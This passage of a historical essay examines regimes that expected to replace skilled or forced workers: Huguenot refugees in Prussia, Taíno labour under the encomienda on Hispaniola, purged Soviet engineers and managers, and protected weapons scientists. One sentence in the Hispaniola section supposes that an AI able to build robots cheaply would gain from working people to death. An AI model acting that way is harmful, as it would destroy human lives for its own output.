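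The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, which lets the equation express differences as percentages. The coefficient *c* measures how much more a manufactory produced if its town had taken in more Huguenots, compared with another that had the same workers, looms and materials. Hornung estimated *c* at about 1.5, meaning that each extra percentage point in a town's Huguenot share in 1700 was associated with about 1.5% more output in 1802. Towns that hosted a colony had an average share of 5.8%, which corresponds to roughly 9% more output than in a town with no Huguenots.

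Hornung considered whether Huguenots had settled in towns that already had good prospects for textiles. He found that towns known for cloth before 1685 were no more productive in 1802 than others, once he accounted for Huguenot settlement. Officials had steered refugees towards towns depopulated by war and plague. Because plague deaths had little to do with a town's suitability for weaving, he also estimated the effect using only the part of Huguenot settlement that earlier population losses predicted, with results between about 1.7 and 3.5. The data covered at most 71 towns, and in most versions the losses predicted settlement too weakly to be fully convincing, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

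Other results suggest that the refugees taught local people. The Huguenot share in 1700 predicted productivity but the share in 1795 did not, so the advantage apparently no longer depended on who lived in the colonies. Manufactories farther from a colony were less productive. Many state loan contracts had required Huguenot owners to train native apprentices, who could carry the methods into other workshops.

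None of this happened quickly. Many of the early manufactories made luxuries that few Prussians could afford, and closed when the subsidies ended. Scoville also saw no immediate benefit to the host countries, though he believed the long-run gains easily repaid the cost of taking in the refugees.

Prussia's gain does not show how much France lost. When a weaver moved from Nîmes to Berlin, France lost one worker in an established trade, which those who stayed could go on practising, while Prussia might gain a new trade. One Huguenot brought a special way of dyeing cloth, and others brought the knitting frame, which replaced stocking-making by hand. An eighteenth-century list, written on the Prussian king's orders and perhaps flattering to him, names 46 occupations that the refugees introduced.

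For the same reason, refugees may have been skilled even if their host country did not benefit. In 1889 the conservative historian Manuel Danvila argued that the Moriscos could not have been enterprising, because they had not made North Africa flourish. But even the Huguenots, who received free houses, loans and tax exemptions, took decades to change Prussian industry. A deported Valencian farmer usually had far less help, and knowledge of one irrigation system is less useful on another river.

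In wartime, however, a rival's gain also hurts the country that lost the workers. Vauban counted the departed sailors against France because they were missing from its ships and now serving on the enemy's. Replacing Protestant weavers with Catholics could repair the damage to French cloth production, but it could not bring back gunners who had joined the Dutch.

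## Rulers who counted on replacements: Hispaniola after 1492

Catholics could take over many of the looms that Huguenot weavers left in France, but the Spanish on Hispaniola knew they had nobody ready to replace the Taíno, who did nearly all the work on the island. Bartolomé de las Casas, a colonist who became a friar and a fierce critic of Spanish rule, reported that Columbus said in 1505 that the Taíno were the island's wealth. *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* (Abad and Maurer, 2021) quotes a version of the remark in which they did "all the work which men and beasts usually do."

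The Taíno died in huge numbers under the colonists, who replaced them first with captives from other islands and then with enslaved Africans. The colonists do not seem to have planned these replacements from the start. In a passage reproduced by the National Humanities Center (2006), Las Casas says they thought of raiding other islands once they saw the number of workers shrinking every day. The hope of replacements therefore explains why the colonists did not slow down after the Taíno began to die, but not why the deaths began.

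### The encomienda

The colonists got their workers through the encomienda, a grant of the forced labour of a group of native people. Medieval Spanish kings had used the same name for grants of temporary control over land captured from Muslims, which they gave to military leaders. On Hispaniola, the holder had to protect the people granted to him and teach them Christianity, and in return he could make them work. Abad and Maurer date the encomienda's formal introduction to 1497, while the Dominican history journal *Clío* (2003) dates the decree that legalised it to 20 December 1503. Colonists had pushed for something like it early on. The men who rebelled against Columbus under Francisco Roldán wanted land and native workers of their own, according to Vásquez Romero's *Encomiendas y etnocidio en el proceso de colonización de La Española* (2020).

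The Crown needed colonists to conquer and settle new territory at their own expense, but it did not want them to become a nobility strong enough to break away. It therefore barred encomienda holders from leaving their grants to their children without royal approval. Officials also redistributed the Taíno several times, so a holder could lose his workers long before he died.

In Livi Bacci's account, holders sent about a third of the able-bodied men to the gold mines for up to ten months a year. These men could not plant crops and rarely saw their wives. The redistributions also broke up communities. In 1514 officials divided the people of 362 chiefs among 498 holders. They moved 30 of the chiefs out of their home districts and split the followers of 37 between different holders. Cook (2002), in *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola*, reports that the 1514 count listed only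 1,592 children among 25,303 people.

Mining also left the island short of food. Livi Bacci imagines 150,000 Taíno in 1502, each growing just enough for one person, and 3,000 Europeans who each eat three times as much. If 12,000 men go to the mines and grow nothing, the island produces 138,000 rations. The Europeans eat 9,000 of them, leaving 129,000 for 150,000 people, a cut of 14%. If the miners and the farmers who supply them and the Europeans get full rations so that they can work, everyone else gets 18% less than a full ration. Livi Bacci's own figure is 36%, but his formula counts the food eaten by the colonists and miners twice, the second time as food for the farmers who grew it.

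The burden on each surviving Taíno grew as others died. With 34,000 Taíno, the same 3,000 Europeans and the same share of men in the mines, the cut in food would be about a third. The actual shortage may have been smaller because the colonists had brought pigs and chickens, but their cattle and goats could destroy crops.

### A commons problem

Livi Bacci reports that holders overworked their workers because they feared losing them in the next redistribution. A holder who let his workers rest and plant would have had more of them later. This is a commons problem, in which each user of a shared resource gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the loss, so together they use it up.

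Suppose ten holders have 100 workers each. A worker treated tolerably brings in 8 pesos of gold a year and survives. A worker driven hard brings in 12 pesos, but 20 in every 100 die within the year. A holder who drives his workers hard for one year gains an extra 400 pesos and causes 20 deaths. His loss from those deaths depends on whether he keeps his own survivors or officials pool all the workers and divide them equally among the holders again.

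| | He keeps the same workers | Officials share out the pool again |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gold this year | 400 pesos | 400 pesos |
| Workers he loses | 20 | 2 |
| Gold he loses in each later year | 160 pesos | 16 pesos |
| Years before the loss cancels the gain | 2.5 | 25 |

A holder who expected to keep his workers for a decade had reason to treat them tolerably. One who expected a redistribution the next year had reason to drive them hard, because the other holders would bear most of the loss. Suppose ten holders start with 1,000 workers, who are redistributed equally each year. If all ten drive them hard and a fifth are lost each year, 800 remain after one year and about 330 after five. Hispaniola had hundreds of holders, so each bore an even smaller share of the loss. Real redistributions were less equal than in this example, but a holder who depended on a governor's favour had no more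 reason to plan ahead.

Replacements make the problem worse. In the example, working someone to death earns the holder an extra 20 pesos. If he can buy a captive for less than that, he profits from working people to death even when he is sure no one will take them from him. The same would be true of an AI that could build robots cheaply enough to replace people.

Some people at the time saw that redistribution did damage. Juan Mosquera, a colonial inspector, had lived through three rounds of it. In 1517 he told an inquiry by Jeronymite friars that the redistributions had harmed the land and many of the Taíno. Hernán Cortés, who had watched the disaster on the islands, at first opposed encomiendas in Mexico and later argued for making them permanent. Abad and Maurer explain that he wanted to secure the conquest politically, but permanent grants would also have given holders more reason to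 keep people alive.

The encomienda did not empty Mexico as it emptied Hispaniola. Mexico had millions of people, who already grew a surplus and paid tribute to their own rulers. In Livi Bacci's model, the Spanish in Mexico could live off that surplus without reducing what the farmers ate.

### How many Taíno there were

Modern estimates of Hispaniola's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million, partly because the first Europeans to give figures had reasons to exaggerate. Columbus and his brother put it at 1.1 million, which Fernlund, in *The Myth of Millions*, calls a sales pitch to investors. Las Casas, who did not arrive until 1502 and wanted to show how much Spanish rule had destroyed, gave numbers between 1 million and 3.5 million.

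Livi Bacci tried to avoid these claims. He estimated how many people the island's crops could feed, how many workers it would have taken to produce the gold, and how many villages there had once been, based on the number of chiefs counted in 1514. Since chiefs inherited their position, he assumed that there had been about as many twenty years earlier, each leading a village of a few hundred people. He concluded that the population had most likely been 200,000 to 300,000, and that fewer than 100,000 or more than 400,000 was improbable.

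Ancient DNA points to a smaller population. In *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues (2020) looked for long identical stretches on the X chromosomes of pairs of men buried on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico. Two men who share such a stretch have a recent common ancestor, which happens more often in a small population. The researchers estimated an effective population of about 3,100 for the two islands together, with a plausible range of 1,530 to 8,150. Effective population is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of shared ancestry. The actual population is usually about three times as large and rarely more than ten times, which suggests 9,000 to 31,000 people, or about 80,000 at most.

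Fernlund infers that about 30,000 people lived on Hispaniola in 1492, but colonial officials still counted nearly 34,000 in 1510, after years of war, hunger and forced labour. Captives from other islands may have raised that count. The genetic estimate also reflects the population over roughly twenty generations before the people in the graves lived, so it could miss rapid growth shortly before Columbus arrived. A population near the top of the genetic range would fit the later counts. Livi Bacci's central estimate is several times higher, but both methods rule out a population in the millions.

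### Disease and forced labour

Three thousand colonists could not have eaten enough to starve millions of people, so if Hispaniola's population was that large, disease is almost the only possible cause of its collapse. The colonists' demands were heavy enough to contribute if the population was only in the tens or low hundreds of thousands.

The first deadly epidemic on record is the smallpox of 1518–1519, by which time the official count had fallen to about 26,000. Livi Bacci finds it odd that no friar, official or colonist mentioned an earlier one, because a fair number of their papers survive. The colonists also had good reason to report one, since it would have cleared them of blame. He writes that people who argued in the 1510s about the decline agreed that the hunt for gold and the encomienda were its main causes.

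Disease may still have arrived much earlier. Cook used letters by Columbus, discovered in the 1980s, that mention smallpox, malaria and other illnesses in connection with the 1493 expedition. The letters suggest that native interpreters returning to Hispaniola with that fleet may have had smallpox. The historian Francisco Guerra had blamed swine flu carried by eight sows from the Canary Islands, but Cook objects that Guerra had no evidence that people and animals fell ill on the voyage. Guitar, in *Documenting the Myth of Taíno Extinction*, believes that illnesses such as measles and influenza killed most of the Taíno, and Fernlund also thinks disease was the main cause of death.

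Livi Bacci calculated how many people smallpox could have killed. In his worst case, the disease infects everyone and kills half, then returns every ten years and kills half of the children born since the last outbreak. Out of 1,000 people, 348 remain after the third outbreak, twenty years after the first. If Hispaniola had 250,000 people in 1492, only about one in ten remained by 1514, so even outbreaks this severe would not account for the fall. If it had 80,000, about a third remained, and such outbreaks could explain the whole decline, though they would have had to go unrecorded.

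Epidemics also cannot explain why so few children were growing up in 1514, unless they killed far more children than adults. Survivors of an epidemic normally have children, and the population begins to recover. On Hispaniola the mines kept husbands away, and Spaniards took many Taíno women as wives or concubines. In the towns of Concepción and Puerto Plata, the encomiendas had eight women for every ten men. Forced labour, hunger and a low birth rate are therefore the best-documented causes of the decline before 1518. Disease probably added to the deaths, but nobody can say by how much.

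### Captives from other islands

The colonists responded to the shortage by taking people from elsewhere. Las Casas described how ships brought captives from the Lucayas, now the Bahamas, to Hispaniola's north coast. Many fell ill on the way, and some died of hunger and thirst below decks. The organisers then divided the survivors into lots according to how much each organiser had invested, mixing old with young and sick with healthy, and separating parents from children.

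The Crown's policy was inconsistent. In 1495 Columbus loaded 500 enslaved Taíno onto ships for Spain, 200 of whom died at sea, and the king and queen soon stopped this trade. In 1501 they ordered the governor of Hispaniola to pay the Taíno wages. But they let colonists enslave people within the Americas who had resisted Spanish rule or been captured by another native group. Raiders eventually reached Florida, Central America and the northern coast of South America, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *African Laborers for a New Empire*.

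The raids spread the commons problem beyond Hispaniola, because no raider had any reason to leave people on an island that another ship might reach next month. Colonists who bought captives paid only the purchase price, and most of the harm fell on the islanders.

### Enslaved Africans and sugar

The raids did not save gold mining on Hispaniola. D'Esposito (2015), in *Auge y ocaso de la primera sociedad minera de América*, describes how Puerto Rico and Cuba overtook the island in the 1510s, and by the 1520s its output was negligible. The deposits were running out at the same time as the workers, so output would eventually have fallen even with a healthy workforce, and the figures cannot show how much of the decline the deaths of the Taíno caused.

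In 1518 Bernardino de Manzanedo, one of three friars the Crown had sent to govern the island, warned the king that the Taíno would die out unless they were freed. He also passed on a request from all the settlers for permission to import enslaved Africans, and supported it because he expected it to raise royal revenue and spare the Taíno some work. He saw that insecure tenure was a problem, and argued that settlers would put down firmer roots if they owned enslaved people outright, as property "which cannot be taken away from them."

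Some Africans were already on Hispaniola, and in 1502 the governor had complained that they were running away together with the Taíno. First Blacks cites the historian Carlos Esteban Deive, who dates the start of large-scale imports of Africans to 1520, as sugar production expanded. Colonists had planted sugar cane in 1493, but it mattered little at first (Ratekin 1994, *La primera industria azucarera en la Española*). The island turned to plantations when the gold ran out, and it had 23 by 1533.

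Guitar compares three early counts of the people on these estates:

| Year | Africans | Native people | Spaniards | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 1,870 | At least 200 | 427 | Perhaps 700 or more |
| 1533 | 1,880 | At least 200 | 412 | 1,525 or more |
| 1545 | At least 3,827 | At least 5,125 | Not given | Not given |

Sugar gave Hispaniola a new economy, but the change took about twenty years from the peak of gold mining, and many colonists left before then. The European population was well under 4,000 in 1517, and large numbers left after the conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards who stayed withdrew towards the capital, Santo Domingo, and French, Dutch and English raiders attacked the exposed parts of the coast. Cambeira is more favourable, describing Santo Domingo as the leading commercial centre of the Americas and arguing that enslaved Africans made up for the earlier loss of population.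 Both accounts can be true, because a busy port and profitable plantations could exist on an island that was otherwise losing people.

The colony therefore recovered in the sense that Spain kept it and planters made money there. This recovery relied on the forced labor of enslaved Africans, which often killed them. Most of the colonists who had come for gold and not found enough of it left for other places. Because they could leave, they did not have to live with the damage they did to the island, which gave them even less reason to preserve its workers.

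### The Taíno who survived

Some Taíno survived, and colonial records undercount them. Officials in 1514 counted only people living under the encomienda and missed those who had fled to the mountains. Census-takers also seem to have classified people by how they lived. They could list the child of a Spaniard and a Taíno woman as Spanish if the child grew up in a town, spoke Castilian and wore European clothes, but as native if the child grew up in a Taíno village.

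Planters also had a motive for hiding native workers. To get permission to import Africans, they had sworn that everyone in their encomiendas was dead. Guitar thinks this is why the counts of 1530 and 1533 both give exactly 200 native people, all on estates along one river. The planters exaggerated their losses to get replacements, unlike Chinese officials in 1958, who hid losses to please Mao.

The 1545 count includes more than 5,000 native people on the sugar estates, yet in 1548 the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo doubted that even 500 remained. Oviedo counted only descendants of the island's original inhabitants, and many of the estate workers may have been captives from other places or their children. Neither number includes everyone of native descent whom the census-takers called Spanish.

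Some Taíno knowledge survived in mixed households. A 1514 survey found that 40% of Spanish men had native wives, according to an article on the history site Bunk. Guitar argues that these women taught their children Taíno ways of preparing food and treating illness, even when the family looked Spanish in public. Fernandes and colleagues estimate that people in the Dominican Republic today have about 6% Indigenous ancestry on average, compared with 14% in Puerto Rico. The New York Times (2020) noted that the Caribbean may contain more Taíno DNA now than in 1491 because about 44 million people live there.

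## Rulers who trained replacements: Soviet engineers, 1928–1941

The Soviet government began training replacements for its engineers at about the same time as it began arresting them, whereas the colonists on Hispaniola looked for new workers only after the Taíno had begun to die. Most Soviet engineers in the 1920s had qualified under the tsar. The Communists needed them to run the mines and railways, but suspected that many of them wanted the old owners back. Stalin was also about to launch a rapid industrialisation drive, which would need far more engineers than the country had. The party therefore set out to train workers and Communists as engineers, who would staff the new factories and gradually replace the old specialists.

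In April 1928 Stalin complained to party members in Moscow that young Soviet experts had learned from books, lacked practical experience and often failed in industry. They could gain experience fastest by working beside the older engineers, some of whom the police had just arrested.

### The trials of 1928 and 1930

In May 1928 the government put 53 engineers and managers from the coal industry on trial in Moscow. The case took its name from Shakhty, a mining town in southern Russia. Prosecutors accused the defendants of flooding mines, wrecking equipment and buying unsuitable machines on the orders of former mine owners living abroad. The prosecution relied heavily on confessions. The court sentenced eleven men to death, and the authorities shot five of them. Accidents and bad purchases were common in mines with worn-out equipment and inexperienced workers, so prosecutors could present real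 failures as sabotage.

The Industrial Party trial followed in November and December 1930. Its eight defendants included Leonid Ramzin, one of the country's leading experts on steam boilers. The prosecution claimed that they led a secret party of about 2,000 engineers who were damaging industry to prepare for an invasion backed by France. No such party existed. The plotters had supposedly picked the industrialist Pavel Ryabushinsky as a minister in their future government, but he had died in 1924. The court sentenced five defendants to death, and the government commuted the sentences to prison terms. Ramzin kept designing boilers as a prisoner, and other imprisoned specialists later worked in prison design bureaus.

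Estimates of how many engineers the police arrested in these years run to several thousand, in a country that had fewer than 50,000 engineers with a degree. In 1929 the police shot the mining engineer Peter Palchinsky without a public trial. He had argued that the government should study transport, labour and local conditions before building giant projects. Engineers who kept their jobs could see that an accident might count as sabotage and criticism of a plan as disloyalty.

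The arrests came too early for the replacement policy to work. An engineering course took several years, so hardly any of the new students had graduated by 1931, when Stalin called for better treatment of the old specialists.

### Training a new generation

Soviet universities and institutes had about 170,000 students in 1927–28 and about 500,000 five years later. Engineering schools took much of the increase. The party sent them thousands of its members, including adult workers who had never finished secondary school. To turn out graduates quickly, the institutes shortened their courses and trained people for very narrow specialities. Some assessed students in groups, so a weak student could pass because of other students' work. In 1932 the government ordered the institutes to bring back entrance examinations and individual marks.

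By the beginning of 1941 the Soviet Union had about 290,000 engineers with degrees, roughly six times as many as in 1928. Even if the police had arrested every engineer who qualified under the tsar, new graduates would have outnumbered them several times over. But these figures don't measure experience, so a new graduate counts the same as someone with twenty years in a steelworks.

Industry did best when the two generations worked together. *Some Details of Growth* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) estimates that output per industrial worker fell by 1.5% a year between 1928 and 1933, then rose by 7% a year until 1937. In the mid-1930s the government held back from arresting managers and specialists. This was only part of the reason for the improvement, because factories begun under the first plan were also opening and millions of former peasants were learning to use the machines in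 them.

### The Great Terror in industry

In June 1936 Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister for heavy industry, publicly praised his officials for their loyalty and hard work. His ministry had dismissed only a handful of enterprise directors since the start of 1935, and the police had arrested nine of them. In September Stalin put Nikolai Yezhov in charge of the NKVD, the political police. According to Davies, Harrison and colleagues, the authorities condemned 2,020 state officials as members of anti-Soviet groups between October 1936 and the end of February 1937, including 585 in the heavy and defence industries and 137 in transport. The party's Central Committee controlled appointments to about 30,000 such posts.

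The January 1937 show trial focused on industry. The main defendant was Georgy Pyatakov, Ordzhonikidze's first deputy, and eleven of the seventeen accused worked in the same ministry. They included the head of the chemical industry and officials whom prosecutors blamed for a recent explosion at Kemerovo, in the Siberian coalfield.

Managers were slow to believe that saboteurs surrounded them. At a Central Committee meeting that began in February, Yezhov complained that none of them had ever phoned him about a suspicious colleague. Anastas Mikoyan, the minister for the food industry, said that the idea of a Communist blowing up his own power station "did not enter my head." Ordzhonikidze, whose commissions had found honest mistakes where the police saw sabotage, had died five days before the meeting, probably by suicide. The arrests then spread throughout industry. Siegelbaum, in *The Great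 Terror*, describes how the police also rounded up criminals, former rich peasants and other "anti-Soviet elements" under quotas for each district.

Khanin (2022), in *The Soviet Economy at a Time of Impending War and Mass Terror*, reports that more than 40% of the officials who ran branches of industry lost their posts, as did 45.3% of enterprise directors. Nearly every economic ministry lost its minister, and some lost two or three in succession. Katz cites a Soviet history which found that only 24% of the people in key railway jobs in November 1938, when Stalin halted the mass arrests, had held them for a year. About 90,000 manual workers were arrested in the first half of 1938, a small share of a workforce of many millions. The terror therefore removed a far larger share of managers and senior officials than of manual workers.

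Most of these managers were not holdovers from the tsar's regime. Katz cites an estimate that about 97% of the directors in heavy industry were party members by the mid-1930s, and many had run the industrialisation drive themselves. Distrust of the old engineers can therefore explain the arrests of 1928–1930 but not those of 1937. Davies, Harrison and colleagues point to a newer fear, Stalin's belief that established officials were hostile to him. Many of them may have blamed him for the famine of 1932–1933, and he expected a war in which hidden enemies would be especially dangerous.

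By 1937 the training programme had made the engineers lost in the purge seem replaceable. Stalin had nobody to take over from the old engineers in 1931, but six years later he had tens of thousands of young graduates and thought they would do the work with more energy.

He had less reason to expect much from the prisoners' labour. According to figures from the Davies volume, cited by Khanin, each rouble the NKVD spent on construction produced about a quarter as much as a rouble spent by the civilian construction ministry. Davies and his co-authors conclude that the police made the arrests for political reasons, not to obtain workers.

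### Why industrial growth slowed

Industry grew much more slowly after 1936, and historians have proposed several causes. The estimates by Nutter and colleagues give the following changes on the previous year:

| | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian products | +17% | +6% | +3% | +2% | −3% |
| Iron and steel | +23% | +4% | +1% | −2% | +4% |
| Transport equipment and farm machinery | +9% | +17% | 0% | −7% | −25% |
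| Weapons and other military products | No estimate | No estimate | +32% | +32% | +26% |

Katz argues that the purges cut growth. She tested this against the usual explanation, preparation for war, with production functions, which are equations that relate output to the capital and labour an industry uses. She mainly used a type that can be written as:

output = *A* × [*d* × capital^(−*r*) + (1 − *d*) × labour^(−*r*)]^(−1/*r*)

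Here *d* sets the relative importance of machines and workers, *r* measures how hard it is to substitute one for the other, and *A* measures how much industry gets out of both. If growth slowed because industry was getting fewer new machines and workers, the terms in the brackets should account for the slowdown. If frightened or inexperienced managers were running the same factories badly, *A* should fall short of its earlier trend.

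A fall in *A* fits Katz's argument but does not prove it. A factory that switches from tractors to tanks also loses output while its workers learn the new job, and a coal shortage can idle even a well-equipped, well-managed factory. Katz therefore also cites a Soviet history from the 1960s, which admitted that "groundless mass repressions" had lowered the standard of technical management and contributed to shortages of iron ore and coke.

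The timing also supports her, since rearmament explains the later years better than the sudden break in 1937. Growth in civilian output fell by almost two-thirds that year, when the purge reached most of industry, but military spending rose mainly afterwards. Khanin cites estimates that it took 8.8% of national output in 1937 and 18.7% in 1940. Rearmament should also have diverted vehicle and tractor factories from civilian work, but the combined output of transport equipment and farm machinery fell only from 1939. In 1937, farm machinery output halved while transport equipment output rose by nearly 40%.

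The trouble in iron and steel is harder to explain by rearmament at any point, since weapons factories needed more of both. It arose partly because the government failed to build new capacity. Khanin reports that by autumn 1940 it had opened five of the twenty blast furnaces planned for that period. This shortfall fits either explanation, since money and builders may have gone to military projects or the purge may have disrupted construction.

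In *The Soviet Economic Crisis of 1936–1940 and the Great Purges* (1993), Roberta Manning argues that the economic slowdown began before the terror and helped cause it. Coal, oil and timber output stagnated or fell in the first half of 1936, and bad weather ruined that year's harvest. In her view, leaders could not admit that their plans were too ambitious, so they looked for saboteurs.

Davies, Harrison and colleagues reject this. They call 1936 a year of unparalleled industrial development and note that the state had enough grain in reserve to prevent a large famine. Khanin thinks they dismiss the economic troubles too quickly. He cites their own previous volume, which reports that daily coal output was almost 15% lower in June 1936 than in December 1935. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because miners often left for farm work in summer and December 1935 fell during a campaign for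 record shifts. But output in December 1936 was still 5% lower than a year earlier.

Coal was important enough for the shortage to alarm Stalin, but that does not explain why he had so many people killed. Manning's argument better explains where the police found their cases. A mine explosion or a missed target gave them a real failure to blame on someone, as at Shakhty in 1928.

### The shortage of new workers

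The purge also does not easily explain why the industrial workforce grew more slowly after 1937. Nutter and colleagues estimate that industrial output, including weapons, grew by about 17% a year from 1933 to 1937 and 3.7% a year from 1937 to 1940, while output per worker grew by 7% and 1.4% a year. By a rough calculation, the number of workers therefore grew by about 9% a year in the first period and just over 2% in the second. Slower growth in the number of workers accounts for slightly more than half of the slowdown in output, and slower growth in output per worker accounts for the rest.

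Khanin suggests that fewer peasants moved to the cities because food supplies had improved in the countryside but not for urban workers. The army was also taking more young men. Even if the purge had left every manager in place, industry could not have kept growing at its earlier pace without another source of workers.

Davies, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *The Soviet economy*, attribute the slowdown in growth to both terror and mobilisation for war, and add that the mid-1930s pace could not have lasted long in any case. They also describe how terror harmed people it did not remove. Because punishment was partly random, working well did not keep anyone safe, and managers diverted effort from production to protecting themselves.

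Monthly output figures from individual factories, matched with the dates when each lost its managers, would do most to settle the dispute. If Katz is right, output should fall after the arrests, and by more than in similar factories that still had their managers. If Manning is right, output should fall before the arrests. If rearmament was the main cause, factories should slow down when they receive military orders, whether or not anyone has been arrested.

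The closest existing comparison is between industry and farming in 1937. Because the purge hurt industrial production but not the harvest, Harrison concludes that factories depended more on central coordination than farms did. But the weather was unusually good that year, which could have hidden some damage to the harvest.

### False accounts at the Kirov Plant

Alex Royt's research on one Leningrad tank factory, the Kirov Plant, comes closer to the evidence needed to resolve the dispute. *Shadow Banking and State Terror under Stalin* (Royt 2026) argues that officials were profiting privately from the planned economy, and that auditors who uncovered this supplied the police with their cases. A factory could get bank credit for invoices and half-finished goods as well as for delivered products, so managers had a reason to overstate output.

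In 1936 the plant spent 117 million roubles on wages when its plan allowed 88 million. Its financial controller reported that the director, M. L. Ter-Asaturov, had gone on paying bonuses after the government banned them. Quality inspectors earned more when they recorded fewer defects. The chief accountant admitted that many bonuses were arbitrary and that the plant had reached 114% of its plan only through accounting additions. A state inspector found that none of the 101 T-28 tanks the plant had recorded as built had passed final acceptance.

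The police removed Ter-Asaturov in September 1937, along with the plant's party secretary and the chairman of its factory committee, and the authorities later executed all three. The plant's failures clearly came before the arrests, as Manning would expect, and they resulted from particular people's choices as well as from impossible targets.

Royt's evidence for bribery and patronage is thinner. He relies on earlier historians for bribes and favours among officials in general, and he has to infer that military buyers took kickbacks because many of the army's files remain closed. A letter that Pyatakov wrote to Stalin in 1928, while working at the State Bank, does show officials abusing their power. He complained that local party bodies were forcing bank managers to hand out cash against Moscow's orders and threatening to expel them from the party if they refused.

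Evidence from one factory also cannot show what started the terror. Davies, Harrison and colleagues find that the NKVD began the cases against supposed saboteurs, with Stalin's encouragement, and that the arrests were already spreading by the autumn of 1936. The Kirov Plant's records suggest that purges hurt production and that poor production in turn led to blame for managers. In the spring of 1937, a senior inspector complained that the plant had not delivered a single T-28 that year. He partly blamed its managers for failing to restore production after an earlier purge of "counter-revolutionary elements."

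Royt's findings also matter for the growth figures. If many factories were reporting unusable goods as finished, the figures overstate both the rapid growth before 1937 and the later slowdown.

### How the replacements performed

The new generation rose very fast. Alexei Kosygin, a future Soviet prime minister, graduated from a textile institute in 1935, was running a mill by 1937 and became minister for the textile industry in January 1939, at 34. In March 1939 Stalin told a party congress that the regime had promoted more than 500,000 young people to leading posts in five years.

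Many of the new ministers had more technical training than the people they replaced. Khanin describes the older ministers as talented organisers who usually had no specialist education but knew how to value the professionals under them. The new appointments were worse in jobs that the leaders thought any educated person could do. After the police shot the director of the statistical office over the 1937 census, neither of the next two directors had studied economics. The State Bank had three chairmen in 1938, none with any experience of banking.

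The new managers struggled most with coordination, which people learn mainly on the job. National planning broke down for a time in early 1938, and the railways had a crisis the same year. In July 1937 a party commission reported to Stalin that the heads of the tank industry were confused and could not repair the damage, which it blamed on sabotage. Managers were panicking, and the year's programme of 700 light tanks was in danger. Kremer's model would predict this sort of trouble, since a tank factory depends on hundreds of suppliers and a new director may not know which to trust.

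The Kirov Plant recovered. Isaak Zaltsman, who had graduated in 1933 and had supported the removal of Ter-Asaturov, became its director in 1938. In 1940 the plant completed more than 200 KVs, a new heavy tank, although the early ones had unreliable gearboxes. Soviet military output more than doubled between 1937 and 1940.

Civilian industry did much less well, producing only about 2% more in 1940 than in 1937. According to official statistics, industrial production as a whole rose by 45% over the same period, but by Western estimates it rose by no more than a fifth. Output per worker was still rising slowly, partly because the government lengthened the working day and week in June 1940. The regime had found enough new managers to keep its factories open and arm its troops, but growth did not return to its earlier rate in those three years.

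Khanin believes the new ministers needed two or three years to learn their jobs and then produced a boom. His main evidence is that railway freight in the first half of 1941 was 10.8% higher than a year earlier, after growing by about 5% a year. But workers were also putting in longer hours, and could go to prison for leaving their jobs without permission. The Soviet Union had also annexed the Baltic states in the summer of 1940, so the later figure may include railways that the earlier one did not. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, before anyone could tell whether the improvement would last.

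## Rulers who protected the few they needed: weapons scientists in China and the Soviet Union

A regime may be able to attack educated people as a group and still keep the few it needs. In 1937 the NKVD arrested Andrei Tupolev, one of the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designers, and then put him back to work under guard. He was still a prisoner, designing bombers, when Germany invaded in June 1941.

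China's leaders tried more deliberately to protect the scientists they needed during the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966 against officials and "bourgeois" intellectuals who he thought were leading the country away from communism. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970, while its universities admitted almost no students. These successes are the best evidence that protecting a few people can work. But rockets also need alloys, instruments and young engineers, and most of the people who made the parts or taught the students had no protection.

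### Soviet prison design bureaus

The Soviet secret police had been using imprisoned specialists since the early 1930s, in bureaus known as *sharashki*. The Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia describes one inside a Leningrad detention centre in 1931–1932, where the prisoners' projects included the secret police's new headquarters and garage. A later one, in the city's Kresty prison, specialised in artillery.

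In prison, Tupolev led a team of 150 specialists. HistoryNet credits the team with two bombers, the Tu-2 and the Pe-2, though the Pe-2 is usually attributed to another prisoner, Vladimir Petlyakov. The prisoners worked under threat of punishment, but the police did not starve or beat them there. Both aircraft were good enough to serve in the war, so skilled work was clearly possible in prison.

However, these men had been designing aircraft before their arrest and would presumably have gone on doing so. The prison bureaus recovered some of the skill lost to the arrests, but only after a delay and without the people the police had already shot. The police had shot the director and the chief engineer of the country's main rocket institute in January 1938. They arrested more than 100 physicists in Leningrad alone in 1937 and 1938, according to the New Statesman (2016).

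Sergei Korolev, a younger engineer at the same rocket institute, also nearly died. The police arrested him in June 1938, when he was 31 and building experimental rockets. He spent months at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he lost many of his teeth to scurvy. He joined Tupolev's prison bureau in 1940 and was released in 1944. In 1957 he led the team that launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Even a regime trying to spare everyone it would later need could not have known in 1938 that he was one of them.

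A useful profession could even make an arrest more likely. In *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (2016), David-Fox reports that the historian Asif Siddiqi found that the secret police targeted some specialists because their skills were useful to the camps. Geologists, for example, ended up in the camps' mines. The police acted in the mistaken belief that forced labour cost nothing. Davies, Harrison and colleagues concluded that the mass arrests had political causes. That may still be true if the need for labour influenced only the choice of some victims.

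After 1945 Stalin was more careful with physicists, because he wanted an atomic bomb. In August 1948 he let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko drive geneticists from their posts. A conference planned for March 1949 was meant to start a similar attack on modern physics, but the authorities cancelled it, apparently because the bomb project relied on relativity and quantum mechanics. Genetics and modern physics offended party doctrine in similar ways, so the different outcomes suggest that military usefulness protected scientists.

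The Soviet Union did not protect everyone who worked on its atomic bomb. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who arrived at the secret weapons centre in 1949 and called it a "symbiosis" of a modern research institute, factories, test sites and "a large prison camp". Prisoners had built the laboratories, the roads and the scientists' houses.

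### The attack on China's teachers and scientists

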